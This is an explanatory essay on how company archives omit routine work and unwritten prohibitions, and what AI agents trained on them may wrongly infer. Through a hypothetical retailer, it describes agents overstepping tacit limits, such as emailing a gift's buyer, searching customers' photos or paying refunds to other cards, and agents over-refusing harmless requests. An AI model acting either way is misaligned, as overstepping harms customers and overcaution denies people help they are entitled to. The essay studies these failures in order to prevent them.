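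People may also label more or fewer events as near misses when the danger hasn't changed. Design World describes a study of NASA, coauthored by the business professor Peter Madsen, which found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project. If near-miss reports doubled after a new safety campaign because staff had become more attentive, an agent could easily conclude that the work had become more dangerous.

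### How deviations become acceptable

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that when a shuttle came back safely with some O-ring damage, NASA's engineers and managers concluded that this much damage was acceptable, and then judged later damage by that standard. She called this process the normalization of deviance, and argued that the managers hadn't knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

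The engineers documented the damage and their reasons for accepting it. An agent trained on those documents before the accident would have known about the problem but also learned to consider it an acceptable risk. Challenger's last launch was the program's twenty-fifth, and the earlier flights didn't prove much about safety. By Li and Zhao's formula, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight.

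The managers' discussion before the launch also left out the flights without O-ring damage, an omission criticized by the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The flights with damage had taken place in both cool and warm weather, but comparing them with the undamaged flights would have revealed a clear pattern. All four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below had damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

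People can also stop recording deviations that everyone accepts, like the five-week returns that one shop's clerks no longer discussed. An agent that found only the early arguments about those returns would be too cautious, while NASA's documents would have made it too bold. An auditor therefore can't assume that normalization always biases an agent in the same direction.

### Archives of failed companies

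The archives that AI developers buy from failed companies could supply some of the evidence that Denrell found missing. According to Krakovsky, Denrell attributes at least half the problem to the fact that data about failures tends to disappear. A failed company's emails may show a confident plan and the warnings against it, both written before anyone knew the result, as well as the eventual loss.

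However, these archives also cover the company's last months, when people may write more than usual. If a company operated for ten years and wrote the same amount each year, 10% of its records would come from its last year. If it wrote three times as much in that year, the share would be 25%. An agent trained on these records could come to see late payments and rushed approvals as ordinary business. This is conjecture, since no published experiment appears to have compared agents trained on failed companies' archives with agents trained on those of similar survivors.

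An agent that knows the companies failed could make the opposite mistake and blame the emergency measures for the failure. Cost cuts may look dangerous because companies make them when they are already in trouble. This would reverse the asthma error, in which intensive care made asthma look safe.

An agent would need records from surviving companies as well as failed ones to learn which practices are dangerous. Suppose 40% of failed companies had paid refunds before inspecting the goods. An agent that saw only those companies' records might take the practice as a warning sign, but if 40% of comparable survivors had done the same, the practice would not help it predict which companies were likely to fail.

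## What an agent learns about forbidden actions

Much of what staff learn about a job is what not to do, and little of it is written down. At the hypothetical retailer, a clerk once asked in the chat whether a customer could have a refund on a friend's bank card, and the manager replied that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase. An agent can find the request, the refusal and perhaps the reason in the chat.

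Other limits are tacit refusals, which involve no such exchange. When someone returns a gift without a receipt, the quickest way to confirm the purchase would be to email the buyer. Clerks don't do this because the buyer would learn that the gift was unwelcome, and they have never asked a manager about it because the answer is obvious.

Clerks also never search a customer's public photos to see whether the customer has worn a returned coat. The search would take a clerk an hour, so nobody has considered whether to forbid it, but an agent could do it in seconds.

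The archive contains nothing about the emails or the photos, so an agent can't tell a tacit refusal from an action that nobody has considered. Staff usually can. Any clerk could answer a question about the emails at once, whereas a question about the photos might start an argument. The legal anthropologist Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, describes asking people in Rhodesia's Sabi valley in 1946 who would have rights to water along an imaginary irrigation channel. They could only guess, because none of them had experience of artificial waterworks. No unwritten rule exists for such questions, so somebody has to make one.

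A capable model may work out the problem with the gift if it considers the buyer. As with ordinary practice, it is most likely to miss local knowledge, such as limits that staff learned from a bad experience or a manager's temper.

An unwritten rule against doing something can get written down when a new clerk asks about what everyone else already knows. A shop that hasn't hired anyone for years may therefore have written down fewer of these rules than one with high turnover, even if both have the same rules.

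### Decisions that never reach the agenda

Political scientists have argued about a similar gap since the 1960s. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected to studies that measured power by who won public decisions. They argued that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up, so that a community decides only "safe" questions. They called this nondecision-making.

Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, replied that the idea was too confused to be a useful analytic tool, partly because it didn't distinguish covert control of the agenda from a more general bias in how a community works. The difference would matter at the retailer too. Suppose no clerk has ever suggested checking the refunds that managers give their own friends. A manager may once have warned the clerks not to raise the subject, in which case they know about the limit and could describe it to someone they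 trusted. Or they may assume that managers' refunds are none of their business, and would be surprised if someone asked about them.

An agent should not adopt the limit in either case. The retailer's owners would probably be glad if somebody checked those refunds. Some of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had not raised harassment with their bosses, and it would be perverse for an agent to learn from their silence that harassment is a forbidden subject. An unwritten limit may protect customers, but it may also protect whoever benefits from it. The absence of records doesn't show which, so someone with authority has to choose which unwritten limits the agent should follow.

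### Bans that leave no trace in the product

In a widely used classification of software architects' decisions by Philippe Kruchten, a decision to leave something out is a ban, or non-existence decision. Anyone can later find a library (a package of ready-made code) that developers added to a product, but if they decide never to use it, the product looks exactly as it would if nobody had thought of it. Bhat, Shumaiev and colleagues note in *Automatic Extraction of Design Decisions from Issue Management Systems* that this makes documenting bans important.

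Their own study shows how easily a dataset can miss bans. The researchers extracted 2,259 issues (tickets for bugs, tasks or new features) from Apache Spark and 420 from Hadoop Common, two open-source projects for processing large amounts of data. Two experienced architects labeled the issues, and the researchers trained a program on more than 1,500 of them to recognize design decisions. The program could also sort decisions into three categories, one of them bans, with about 83% accuracy.

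However, the labeling rules counted an issue as a ban only if it removed something that already existed, such as the numpy library in a component of Spark. The researchers also selected only issues with a status such as "fixed" or "implemented", and used the summary and description but not the comments. If a team rejected a proposal to add a library, the issue's status would normally have excluded it, and the team's reasons would often have been in the comments.

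These choices made sense for a study of software changes. But an agent that learned from the same data would see what the projects had removed and learn almost nothing about what they would refuse to add.

Architecture documents may fill part of the gap. Keim, Hey and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy for Design Decisions in Software Architecture Documentation*, give the example of a rule that small, separate services should not depend on one another. They also disagree with Kruchten's view that bans concern only the parts of a system, because a team can ban a tool or a way of working, for instance for legal reasons. An agent that knew the product perfectly could still break a ban on a tool or a way of working.

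### Learning limits from disputes

An old argument in anthropology supports learning limits from records of trouble. Karl Llewellyn and E. Adamson Hoebel studied the law of the Cheyenne, a Native American people, through "trouble cases", in which someone had broken a norm or people had come into conflict. Their 1941 book described these cases as "the safest main road into the discovery of law". Gluckman, in *Limitations of the Case Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, calls the book innovative and praises Hoebel for insisting on the method.

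One reason to prefer cases is that people's statements of a rule can be misleading. Holleman learned this in 1938 while talking with a Zulu headman and several other men. A young woman had bought a goat with money from selling her clay pots. The men agreed that under Zulu law the goat belonged to her husband, who could sell it without asking her. When Holleman asked for an example, the headman answered that no man would ever do that, because it would be like stealing from his wife.

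In this example, the stated rule permitted the sale, but an unstated refusal ruled it out. An agent that knows a company's policy but not its practice is in the position Holleman would have been in if he had stopped after the first answer.

Some time later, he came across a real dispute. A man had sold some of his wife's chickens against her wishes and bought himself a shirt. The local headman scolded both, the wife for not listening to her husband and the husband for neglecting his wife. He did not say whether the husband had the right to sell the chickens. The dispute revealed a duty to keep the peace at home that nobody had mentioned when stating the rule.

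Programs can look for limits in a similar way. In norm mining, an approach developed by Savarimuthu and colleagues, a software agent watches for sanctions and looks for the actions that came before them. Suppose the retailer tried this with 12 written warnings to clerks. The clerk had just opened the till in all 12 cases and had just paid a refund to the wrong card in 9. A program that counted only what came before a warning would rank opening the till as the worse offense.

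To avoid this mistake, the program needs examples of refunds that did not lead to a warning. Clerks open the till for every cash refund and almost never get a warning for it, but few of those refunds are discussed in the archive. The program also needs somebody to have caught the clerk and written down the warning. It would find very little in an archive without disciplinary records, such as the one Spirit sold.

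### What disputes leave out

Holleman wanted to keep using trouble cases, which he called the most stimulating part of his fieldwork, but he objected that some parts of life produce many disputes and others hardly any. Among the Shona in Rhodesia, he found plenty of quarrels about bridewealth, the payments that a marriage contract required. The Shona also prohibited marriage between blood relatives, in principle no matter how distant, and between most relatives by marriage. He learned of far too few breaches of these prohibitions to work out the principles behind them.

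An archive of Shona disputes would therefore have contained a lot of detail about late payments and almost nothing about whom a person could marry. A company's records would have the same gap, because the better people respect a prohibition, the fewer cases there are for an agent to learn it from.

A single dispute can also be misleading. In 1946 a man Holleman calls M began preparing a field that another man, N, had left eight to ten years earlier, and N wanted it back. Several groups of informants had already told Holleman that the earlier occupier always had the stronger claim, and he knew of several cases where a newcomer had given way without fuss. Yet the headman decided for M, partly because N had never told him he wanted to return.

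Holleman couldn't explain the decision until months later, when his assistant came back from a beer party where N had caused trouble. People there said this kind of behavior was why the headman preferred to give the land to M. Nobody had mentioned it at the hearing. This was the only dispute on this point to reach a recognized court in the area, so an agent with only the court's records would have learned the opposite of the usual rule. Holleman concluded that where disputes are rare, researchers should use untroubled cases to check the trouble cases, rather than the other way round.

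An agent could make a related mistake by testing a company's policies against its tickets. Leopold Pospisil, who studied the Kapauku Papuans, wrote down about 120 of their rules and compared them with disputes. If no decision confirmed a rule, he called it dead and did not count it as law. Holleman objected that real disputes involve more issues than a single rule can cover. Another problem is that a prohibition everybody obeys may never come up for a decision. An agent that discarded every policy no ticket confirmed could therefore lose the most widely obeyed prohibitions first.

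Some untroubled cases leave evidence. The people Holleman studied often married and transferred land in front of a headman or family heads, who could object. He argued that such events deserve the same attention as disputes, because people with authority had in effect tested them. Approvals without comment in a company's review system are roughly comparable, if the reviewers actually looked at the work.

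### Which disputes reach a decision

Even where disputes are common, those that reach a decision are unlikely to be typical. Priest and Klein give the best-known explanation in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), which models why some lawsuits go to trial and others settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, reviews the model and four decades of replies.

In the model, every dispute has a position on a line that represents how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on that line. The plaintiff would win every case on one side of it and lose every case on the other. Both parties know the standard, but each can only estimate where their own case lies. They go to trial if

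plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance − defendant's estimate of the same chance > (cost of a trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages

Suppose the damages are $50,000 and a trial would cost the two parties together $10,000 more than a settlement. They would go to trial only if their estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points.

Klerman and Lee use an example to show why this makes close cases more likely to go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, the plaintiff estimates a 50% chance of winning. A defendant who places the case one standard error lower puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The estimates differ by 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard errors below the standard, and the defendant again places it one lower, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much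 as before, but both are almost certain the defendant would win, so they settle.

If the retailer's disputes work similarly, an agent could learn from them where a limit lies. Suppose the archive contains 20 arguments about late returns, made between day 32 and day 38, and managers approved every return up to day 35 and none after. An agent could reasonably infer a limit of 35 days, although the written policy allows only 30. But the 20 arguments would look the same whether 10 or 1,000 other customers had kept their coats because they knew it was too late. And a limit that nobody tests, like the one on emailing the buyer of a gift, produces no arguments.

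Priest and Klein's more famous prediction is that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, the cases that still go to trial lie closer to the standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them, whatever the standard is. This requires both parties to have equal stakes. The model also assumes that their errors are independent and don't favor either party, and that they settle whenever a settlement would leave both better off.

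The prediction of a 50% win rate has held up less well than the basic idea. Priest and Klein took the settlement rate to be 99% because only 1% of US cases went to trial, but judges decide many other cases without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the US, and often at 20% or less elsewhere. Real parties are therefore much less accurate at predicting trial outcomes than the 50% result requires, and most studies of actual trials find a win rate other than 50%. Nearly every model and most of the evidence do support the basic idea that trials are not a random sample of disputes. Thomas (1995) also found experimental support for such a selection effect in *The Trial Selection Hypothesis without the 50 Percent Rule*.

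But selection doesn't always favor close cases. In more recent models, one party knows more than the other. A defendant who knows that the plaintiff has a strong case is keener to settle, so the remaining trials overrepresent weak claims. In a study of medical malpractice that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test, 10% of claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. In private prosecutions in thirteenth-century England, by contrast, the weaker cases tended to settle. For a time judges sent settled cases to juries anyway, and juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases that had not settled. A third study, of lawsuits in New York City, found little or no selection.

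Someone preparing an archive can therefore expect selection but shouldn't assume that the recorded decisions are close to the limit. Clerks are more like the informed party, since they usually know which requests a manager would refuse. The retailer's managers approved 150 of 200 exceptions, or 75%. If clerks had thought of another 100 but not requested them because they knew managers would refuse, the approval rate across all 300 would have been only 50%. An agent that expected 75% of unusual ideas to be acceptable would be far too confident about the ones clerks don't raise.

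### When an absence is evidence

The absence of an action from the archive can still be informative. It depends on how many records there would be if people were allowed to do it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the retailer forbids emailing the buyer of a gift. There have been 500 returns in which a clerk could have done so, and the archive mentions no such email. If forbidden actions never occur, Bayes' rule gives

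probability that it is forbidden = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ)

Here p is the probability before looking at the archive, n is the number of opportunities, and q is the chance that one opportunity would leave a record of the action if it were permitted. The term (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that a permitted action would leave no record.

| Records of the action if permitted | Expected in 500 opportunities | Chance of finding none | Probability that it is forbidden |
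|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 opportunities | 5 | 0.7% | 94% |
| 1 per 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 15% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |

The first and last rows could describe the same shop, whose archive contains discussions of 1% of routine cases. If clerks who were free to email buyers would do so every time, the archive should contain about five mentions of it, and finding none is strong evidence of a prohibition. If they would email buyers for only one in 100 returns, because they usually find the purchase in the till's log, the archive would probably contain no mention whether or not emailing was prohibited. Finding none then barely moves the probability of a prohibition from 10%. Raising it to 94% would take 50,000 opportunities rather than 500.

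The value of q is therefore crucial, and an audit can only partly measure it. An auditor can measure how often staff record an action they take, but has to guess how often they would take it if it were permitted, unless a comparable shop permits it. For the photo search, q is close to zero because clerks wouldn't spend an hour on it even with permission, so its absence from the archive is no evidence that anyone would object.

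The formula assumes that forbidden actions never occur, so a single recorded email would prove that clerks are allowed to send them, even if the clerk had broken the rule. Suppose instead that there would be one record per 10,000 opportunities if the emails were forbidden and one per 100 if they were permitted. With no record in 500 opportunities, the probability of a prohibition is still 94%. With one record, it falls to 14% rather than to zero. An agent would learn more from a record of the manager's reaction than from either calculation.

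The calculation also treats the opportunities as independent. If one manager tells the whole shop to keep such matters out of the chat, 500 missing records result from one decision, and they are much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Inferring constraints from what people do

Robotics researchers have made this reasoning more systematic. They assume that a person pursues a known goal, expressed as a reward, which is a score for each course of action. They then predict what the person would do without restrictions and look for high-scoring options that the person never takes.

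Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a course of action as growing exponentially with its reward. Forbidding options with a combined probability of m makes each remaining option 1 ÷ (1 − m) times as likely, because the probabilities must still add up to one. The method looks for the prohibition that makes the observed behavior most likely without ruling out anything people did.

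Suppose clerks who have a gift but no receipt can email the buyer, search the till's log or call head office. Based on the time each option takes, the model predicts that they will email in 50% of cases, search the log in 49% and call in 1%. They search the log in all 20 observed cases. A ban on emailing the buyer would make those 20 choices about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. A ban on calling head office would make them only 1.2 times as likely, since clerks would rarely call anyway.

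Yet even the ban on calling head office improves the fit a little. If the method could choose any set of prohibitions, it would always forbid everything that nobody had done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one prohibition at a time and stopping when the next would improve the fit too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another version, which balances the fit against the size of the set of prohibitions.

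Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated grid, using 100 journeys from one corner to another. It found several of the true restrictions but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move hardly any traveler would have made even if it were allowed. When the researchers used fewer than ten journeys and a very low stopping threshold, many of the prohibitions it inferred were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle from their paths, but it missed part of it and inferred three restrictions that didn't exist.

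Later methods handle more complicated behavior. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a program to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraints. It then compares the situations the program gets into with those of the expert and tightens the constraints where they differ. These two steps repeat, so the program keeps discovering shortcuts that the expert avoids.

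*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method for learning what is forbidden from an expert's safe behavior alone. The method first uses the expert's movements to learn how the system responds to each action. It then generates alternatives close to what the expert did that would have earned more reward, and treats them as examples of what is forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, it led to safer behavior with less data than earlier methods that also learn from stored data.

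The approach suits tacit refusals in principle, because it needs no record of a refusal. Emailing the buyer is quick, useful and never done, which is just the pattern it looks for. But it makes demands that an archive of tickets and chats can rarely meet:

- It needs ordinary choices, which are the ones the archive mostly leaves out.
- It needs to know what people were trying to achieve. As *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, several combinations of goals and constraints can explain the same behavior. Clerks who never offer to collect a return from a customer's home may be obeying a ban, or may just think it isn't worth the drive.
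- It needs people who pursue the goal well. A clerk who has never thought of emailing the buyer looks the same as one who has rejected the idea.
- Scobee and Sastry's version needs behavior without a single breach. If one clerk once emailed a buyer, or a manager once allowed it, the method can no longer infer the full prohibition.

People's surroundings also contain evidence of what they avoid doing. Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could learn people's preferences from a room they have been living in. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is still intact, people have probably taken care not to knock it over. To infer this, the robot has to know how the room could have changed, including that vases break and don't repair themselves.

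If thousands of refunds in the retailer's payment records all went to the card used for the purchase, clerks may well regard any other card as forbidden. The records include every refund, so this conclusion doesn't depend on what anyone chose to write about. But someone has to check whether the till's software can send money to another card. If it can't, the records don't show what clerks think is acceptable, and an agent with direct access to the bank could make refunds that the till had always prevented. The archived chats record too little ordinary work to support the same reasoning.

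### Silence as permission and rarity as prohibition

An agent can mistake the lack of a written refusal for permission because it overestimates how often people write refusals down. It can also make the opposite mistake and treat an action as forbidden because it finds no written example of it, which comes from overestimating how often people record ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent starts with a 10% probability that an action is forbidden and finds no written refusal. If it believes that 90% of prohibitions lead to a written refusal, it will lower the probability to about 1%. That may be reasonable for return deadlines, which customers and clerks often argue about. For a limit that nobody would question, the chance of a written refusal is close to zero, so the probability should stay close to 10%. The agent would be most overconfident that an action is allowed when the limit is one that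 staff find most obvious, and these limits probably include some of the most serious.

Training in a simulated workplace could make this worse. If the simulation's builders penalize only actions that managers refused in writing, emailing the buyer of a gift saves time and carries no penalty, so reinforcement learning would make it more likely. An agent seeking a high score is likely to discover the higher-reward alternatives that Zhang and colleagues treat as probably forbidden.

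The opposite mistake could make an agent refuse harmless requests or skip necessary work. Clerks at the retailer inspect every returned coat and never record it. If an agent expected 1% of inspections to leave a record and found none in 500 returns, it would conclude with 94% confidence that inspecting coats was forbidden. General knowledge would probably stop a capable model from going that far, but it might help less with unusual requests. The mistake would then harm people with unusual needs, such as a deaf customer who asks to arrange a return by text message when no ticket contains anything similar.

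Some learning methods are designed to favor caution. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) aims to assign a higher value, on average, to actions that experts have demonstrated than to other actions. This makes sense for a robot whose demonstrations cover normal operation. If an archive omits 99% of routine refunds, the same preference would steer an agent toward whatever people did in disputes.

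We can only infer how far language models make either mistake when they learn from an archive, because Scobee and Sastry studied a grid and people walking, and Zhang and colleagues simulated robots. The retailer could test its own agent on prohibitions missing from its records, and interviewing staff first can reveal many of them.

When neither the archive nor general knowledge settles the matter, the agent can ask a manager. Under DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule, an agent that sees a 10% chance that an action is forbidden should ask if a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as having to ask. Emailing the buyer of a gift could easily meet that test, because nobody can take the email back, but replying to a deaf customer by text message wouldn't. If the agent asks about the email and the retailer keeps the manager's answer where the agent can find it, that answer will be the first written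 record of a limit clerks have always observed.

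## Correcting the archive before an agent uses it

Once a company knows its record rates, it can correct some of an archive's errors with arithmetic. But to learn what nobody wrote down, it has to watch people work and ask them about it.

### Reweighting the records

Inverse-probability weighting gives each record a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of cases of its type that get recorded. At the hypothetical retailer, 90% of exceptions and 1% of routine refunds leave a recorded discussion, so each recorded exception counts as about 1.1 cases and each recorded routine refund counts as 100.

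| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 180 | 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 200 |
| Routine refunds | 98 | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 | 9,800 |

In the weighted archive, exceptions again make up 2% of cases. A developer who fine-tunes a model can apply the weights by drawing training examples in proportion to them. But these weights don't account for how much text each case contributes. If an exception has ten messages and a routine refund has one, exceptions will still supply 17% of the weighted messages. The developer can prevent this by dividing each case's weight by its number of messages.

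Weights are harder to use with retrieval because a search program ranks passages by how well they match the question. The retailer could instead state the base rate in the agent's instructions, or attach a note to each retrieved dispute saying that such cases make up 2% of refunds. It would have to test whether this information affects the agent's answers.

Weighting also has a cost in precision. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information:

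effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

For the retailer this is 10,000² ÷ (180 × 1.11² + 98 × 100²), or about 102. The 278 discussions therefore describe refunds in general about as precisely as a random sample of 102 refunds would. Nearly all of that information comes from the 98 routine records. For questions about exceptions alone, such as how often managers approve them, all 180 exceptions still count fully.

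A large weight also magnifies anything odd about a record. If one of the 98 routine refunds involved a customer who paid in foreign currency, the weighted archive will count that customer 100 times. The method assumes that recorded routine refunds resemble the unrecorded ones, but somebody had a reason to mention those 98, perhaps because a new clerk was unsure of the procedure. The retailer could calculate separate weights for new and experienced clerks, but each group would then have fewer records.

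Collecting more routine records helps much more than refining the weights. If staff wrote up 500 randomly chosen routine refunds, the effective sample size would rise from 102 to about 620. An easier option is to turn rows of the till's log into short records, each with the date, item, receipt number and amount. These would have the right proportions from the start, but they would omit anything the till doesn't log, such as the clerk looking the coat over.

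### When the record rate is zero or unknown

In a weighted archive, recorded cases stand in for similar ones that nobody recorded. Tacit refusals are never recorded, so no case can stand in for them, and the weight would be 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A low record rate can also leave the archive with no case to weight. If the retailer has 20 suspected thefts and each has a 5% chance of being discussed in writing, there is a 36% chance that the archive contains none of them. If it contains one, that case has to stand in for all 20, and an agent may conclude that every theft looks like it.

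A company that doesn't know its record rates can still work out a range that must contain the true share. The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1989 starting with no assumptions about the missing cases. The range is then as wide as the share of missing cases, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. Suppose the retailer knows that it handled 10,000 requests and has 278 discussions, but has never audited them. Anywhere from none to all of the other 9,722 requests could be exceptions, so the true share is between 1.8% and 99%.

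These bounds are too wide to guide decisions at a refund desk. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran considered such bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so conservative. Srivastava and Sah point out that bounds on AI incident rates widen as the share of unreported incidents grows.

An assumption about how selective the records are can narrow the range. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) did this for early COVID-19 figures by assuming a limit on how much more likely infected people were than others to get tested. If the retailer's staff are sure that an exception is at least ten times as likely as a routine refund to be discussed, the upper bound falls from 99% to 15.5%.

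*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) calls better data a more satisfactory remedy than stronger assumptions, and recommends testing people at random. Suppose the retailer likewise checks 300 randomly chosen requests that have no discussion and finds no exceptions. Dividing 3 by the number of cases checked gives a 95% upper limit, so the retailer can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of undiscussed requests are exceptions, which puts the overall share between 1.8% and 2.8%.

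### Observing ordinary work

People will write down ordinary details when the instructions ask for them, as Kamath and colleagues found with captions. But staff who describe their own work may leave out steps they no longer notice. Airlines deal with this through Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), the cockpit observations that the lawmakers wanted left out of the Spirit sale. These audits take place on regularly scheduled flights.

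Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, trace these audits to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what a new teamwork course had taught them. Delta's regular checks were good at showing whether pilots were proficient, but not how crews normally worked together. Delta and researchers at the University of Texas told the pilots that the new observations were not tests, and collected more than 450 observations within three months. By 2018, The LOSA Collaborative, which runs many of these audits, had helped more than 80 operators make 25,000 observations, according to AIN (2018).

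In a line operations safety audit, an observer notes threats that the crew did not cause but has to manage, such as bad weather or a mistake by ground staff. The observer also notes the crew's own errors, who caught them and what happened next, and writes an account of the whole flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), contrasts this with programs that start from an outcome, such as a flight that exceeded a set limit or an event that a pilot reported. Most audited flights are successful. The observer records a storm that the crew handled well, even though it would probably never lead to an incident report.

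The guidance recommends at least 50 observations per aircraft fleet, spread across as many crews as possible, with each fleet's share of observations matching its share of departures. Each observer should cover only 10 to 15 flights, since writing up one flight often takes three to four hours, according to Klinect and colleagues. An airline should also wait at least a year after a major accident before observing flights, because its pilots will be too sensitive to observation to behave normally.

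A sample of 50 flights gives only a rough estimate. If 8 of them (16%) had an unstable approach to the runway, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The FAA's guidance gives an invented example in which the rate falls from 16% in one audit to 12% in the next, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. With 300 flights in each audit, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the true rate had not changed.

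Larger changes are more convincing. Continental Airlines held an audit in 1996, trained all its pilots in managing errors, and held another audit in 2000. The airline's own manager of human factors training reported that approaches failing its stability criteria fell by 70%. Nobody compared Continental with an airline that had changed nothing, so other causes may have contributed.

The method depends on pilots behaving normally in front of an observer, and the FAA warns that pilots may put on an "angel" performance if they suspect management of spying. For this reason, crews can refuse to be observed, observers don't record names, dates or flight numbers, and management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. Klinect and colleagues, who developed the method, knew of no pilot disciplined because of an observation in more than 2,200 flights.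 The right to refuse could bring back some selection bias, since crews with bad habits may be more likely to refuse, but Klinect and colleagues report that refusals are rare.

Airlines have also extended the method beyond the cockpit. *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (Flight Safety Digest, 2005) reports work to adapt it to flight dispatch, the ramp (where aircraft park) and air traffic control. *The Line Operations Safety Audit Program* (Ma, Pedigo and colleagues, 2011) describes its extension to maintenance and ramp work.

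An office or shop version would sample ordinary cases rather than flights. The retailer could choose branches and hours at random, in proportion to the number of refunds, and send clerks from other branches to watch. For each refund, the observer would note what the clerk checked and in what order, what other options were available, and whether anyone wrote anything down. The retailer could then estimate how often staff leave a written record, without identifying the clerk. Two hundred observed refunds would include only about four exceptions, so the retailer would still need the archive to learn how managers handle those.

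After an airline audit, a group of staff compares the entries with the manuals and deletes any "error" for which there is no written procedure. The retailer would need to change this part of the method and keep such entries in a separate list. If an observer from another branch thinks a clerk forgot a step that no policy mentions, that step may be one of the unwritten routines missing from the archive.

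Observers can't see a worker decide against an option. When a customer returns a gift without a receipt, an observer can note that the clerk searched the till's log, but has to ask why the clerk didn't email the buyer instead.

### Asking about refusals and limits

If an interviewer asks clerks what they must never do, most will probably repeat the written policy, just as Holleman's Zulu informants gave the stated rule until he asked for an example. An interviewer therefore does better to start by asking about actual cases.

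Critical-incident interviews do this. Li and Zhao describe one version, the Critical Decision Method, in which an expert recalls an unusual case and the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, how they judged the situation and what they needed to know. At the retailer, the most useful questions might be what else the clerk could have done at a given point and why they didn't, because the answer may be a limit that nobody has written down.

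But a limit that everyone observes may never have caused an incident. Li and Zhao also discuss a technique by the psychologist George Kelly that works without an incident. The interviewer names three things and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. For a gift without a receipt, the three could be searching the till's log, calling head office and emailing the buyer. A clerk might answer that the first two stay inside the company, while an email would tell the buyer that the gift was unwelcome. The clerk has stated both the limit and the reason for it, even though nobody has ever broken it.

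The interviewer still has to think of options such as emailing the buyer. They can find more by listing what the agent will be able to do, such as send email, search the web and pay money to any card, and asking a language model for shortcuts that use each ability. Li and Zhao recommend a similar division of labor, in which AI suggests counterexamples and questions while people remain responsible for the answers. Someone with authority then has to decide which of the reported limits the agent should follow, and make rules for any shortcuts that are also new to the clerks.

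### The O-I-B-A-R method on one refund rule

Li and Zhao's own method turns remembered failures into more precise rules. They call it O-I-B-A-R, after its five stages: OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. Between BUT and ACTION, the user compares the cases and works out what to ask next time. The table uses invented cases to apply the method to the retailer's rule that refunds go to the card used for the purchase.

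| Stage | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN | A judgment that could be wrong, and where it applies | For refunds in the shop, the money should go to the card used for the purchase |
| IS | A condition under which it holds | The customer presents that card |
| BUT | A real case in which following it failed | A customer presented the card, but the bank had closed the account, and the refund went missing for three weeks |
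| Comparison | The fact that made the difference | Whether the account is still open |
| Question | What to find out before acting | "Is the account for this card still open?" |
| ACTION | What to do once the answer is known | If it is open, pay to the card; if not, ask a manager to approve another way of paying |
| RESULT | What happened, and whether the rule has to change | The customer received the money the same day |

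The entry under BUT should give a fact the rule overlooked, such as the closed account. "The customer doesn't have the card" would add nothing, because it only reverses the entry under IS. The two cases should also differ in only one fact that matters. If the failed refund had also been five weeks late, the retailer would need a separate comparison for the delay.

The result can confirm the rule or change it in one of two ways. If refunds still arrive safely during the first month after an account closes, the retailer only has to move the limit. But suppose a customer says the account is closed, gets cash instead, and turns out to have bought the coat with a stolen card. The state of the account can't explain that failure, so the retailer also has to ask who owns the card.

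The question also gives the agent a precise reason to escalate. The agent asks for help when it can't find out whether the account is open, instead of passing on every "complex" refund. Li and Zhao expect this to reduce both missed and needless escalations.

That is still only a hypothesis, because Li and Zhao's August 2026 paper proposes the method without testing it on staff or agents. The paper outlines a small trial that would compare ordinary rules with expanded ones on ordinary cases, exceptions that weren't used to write the rules, and cases missing a key fact. Li and Zhao say the method would lose support if analysts couldn't agree on which facts matter, or if a fixed checklist worked equally well on new kinds of failure.

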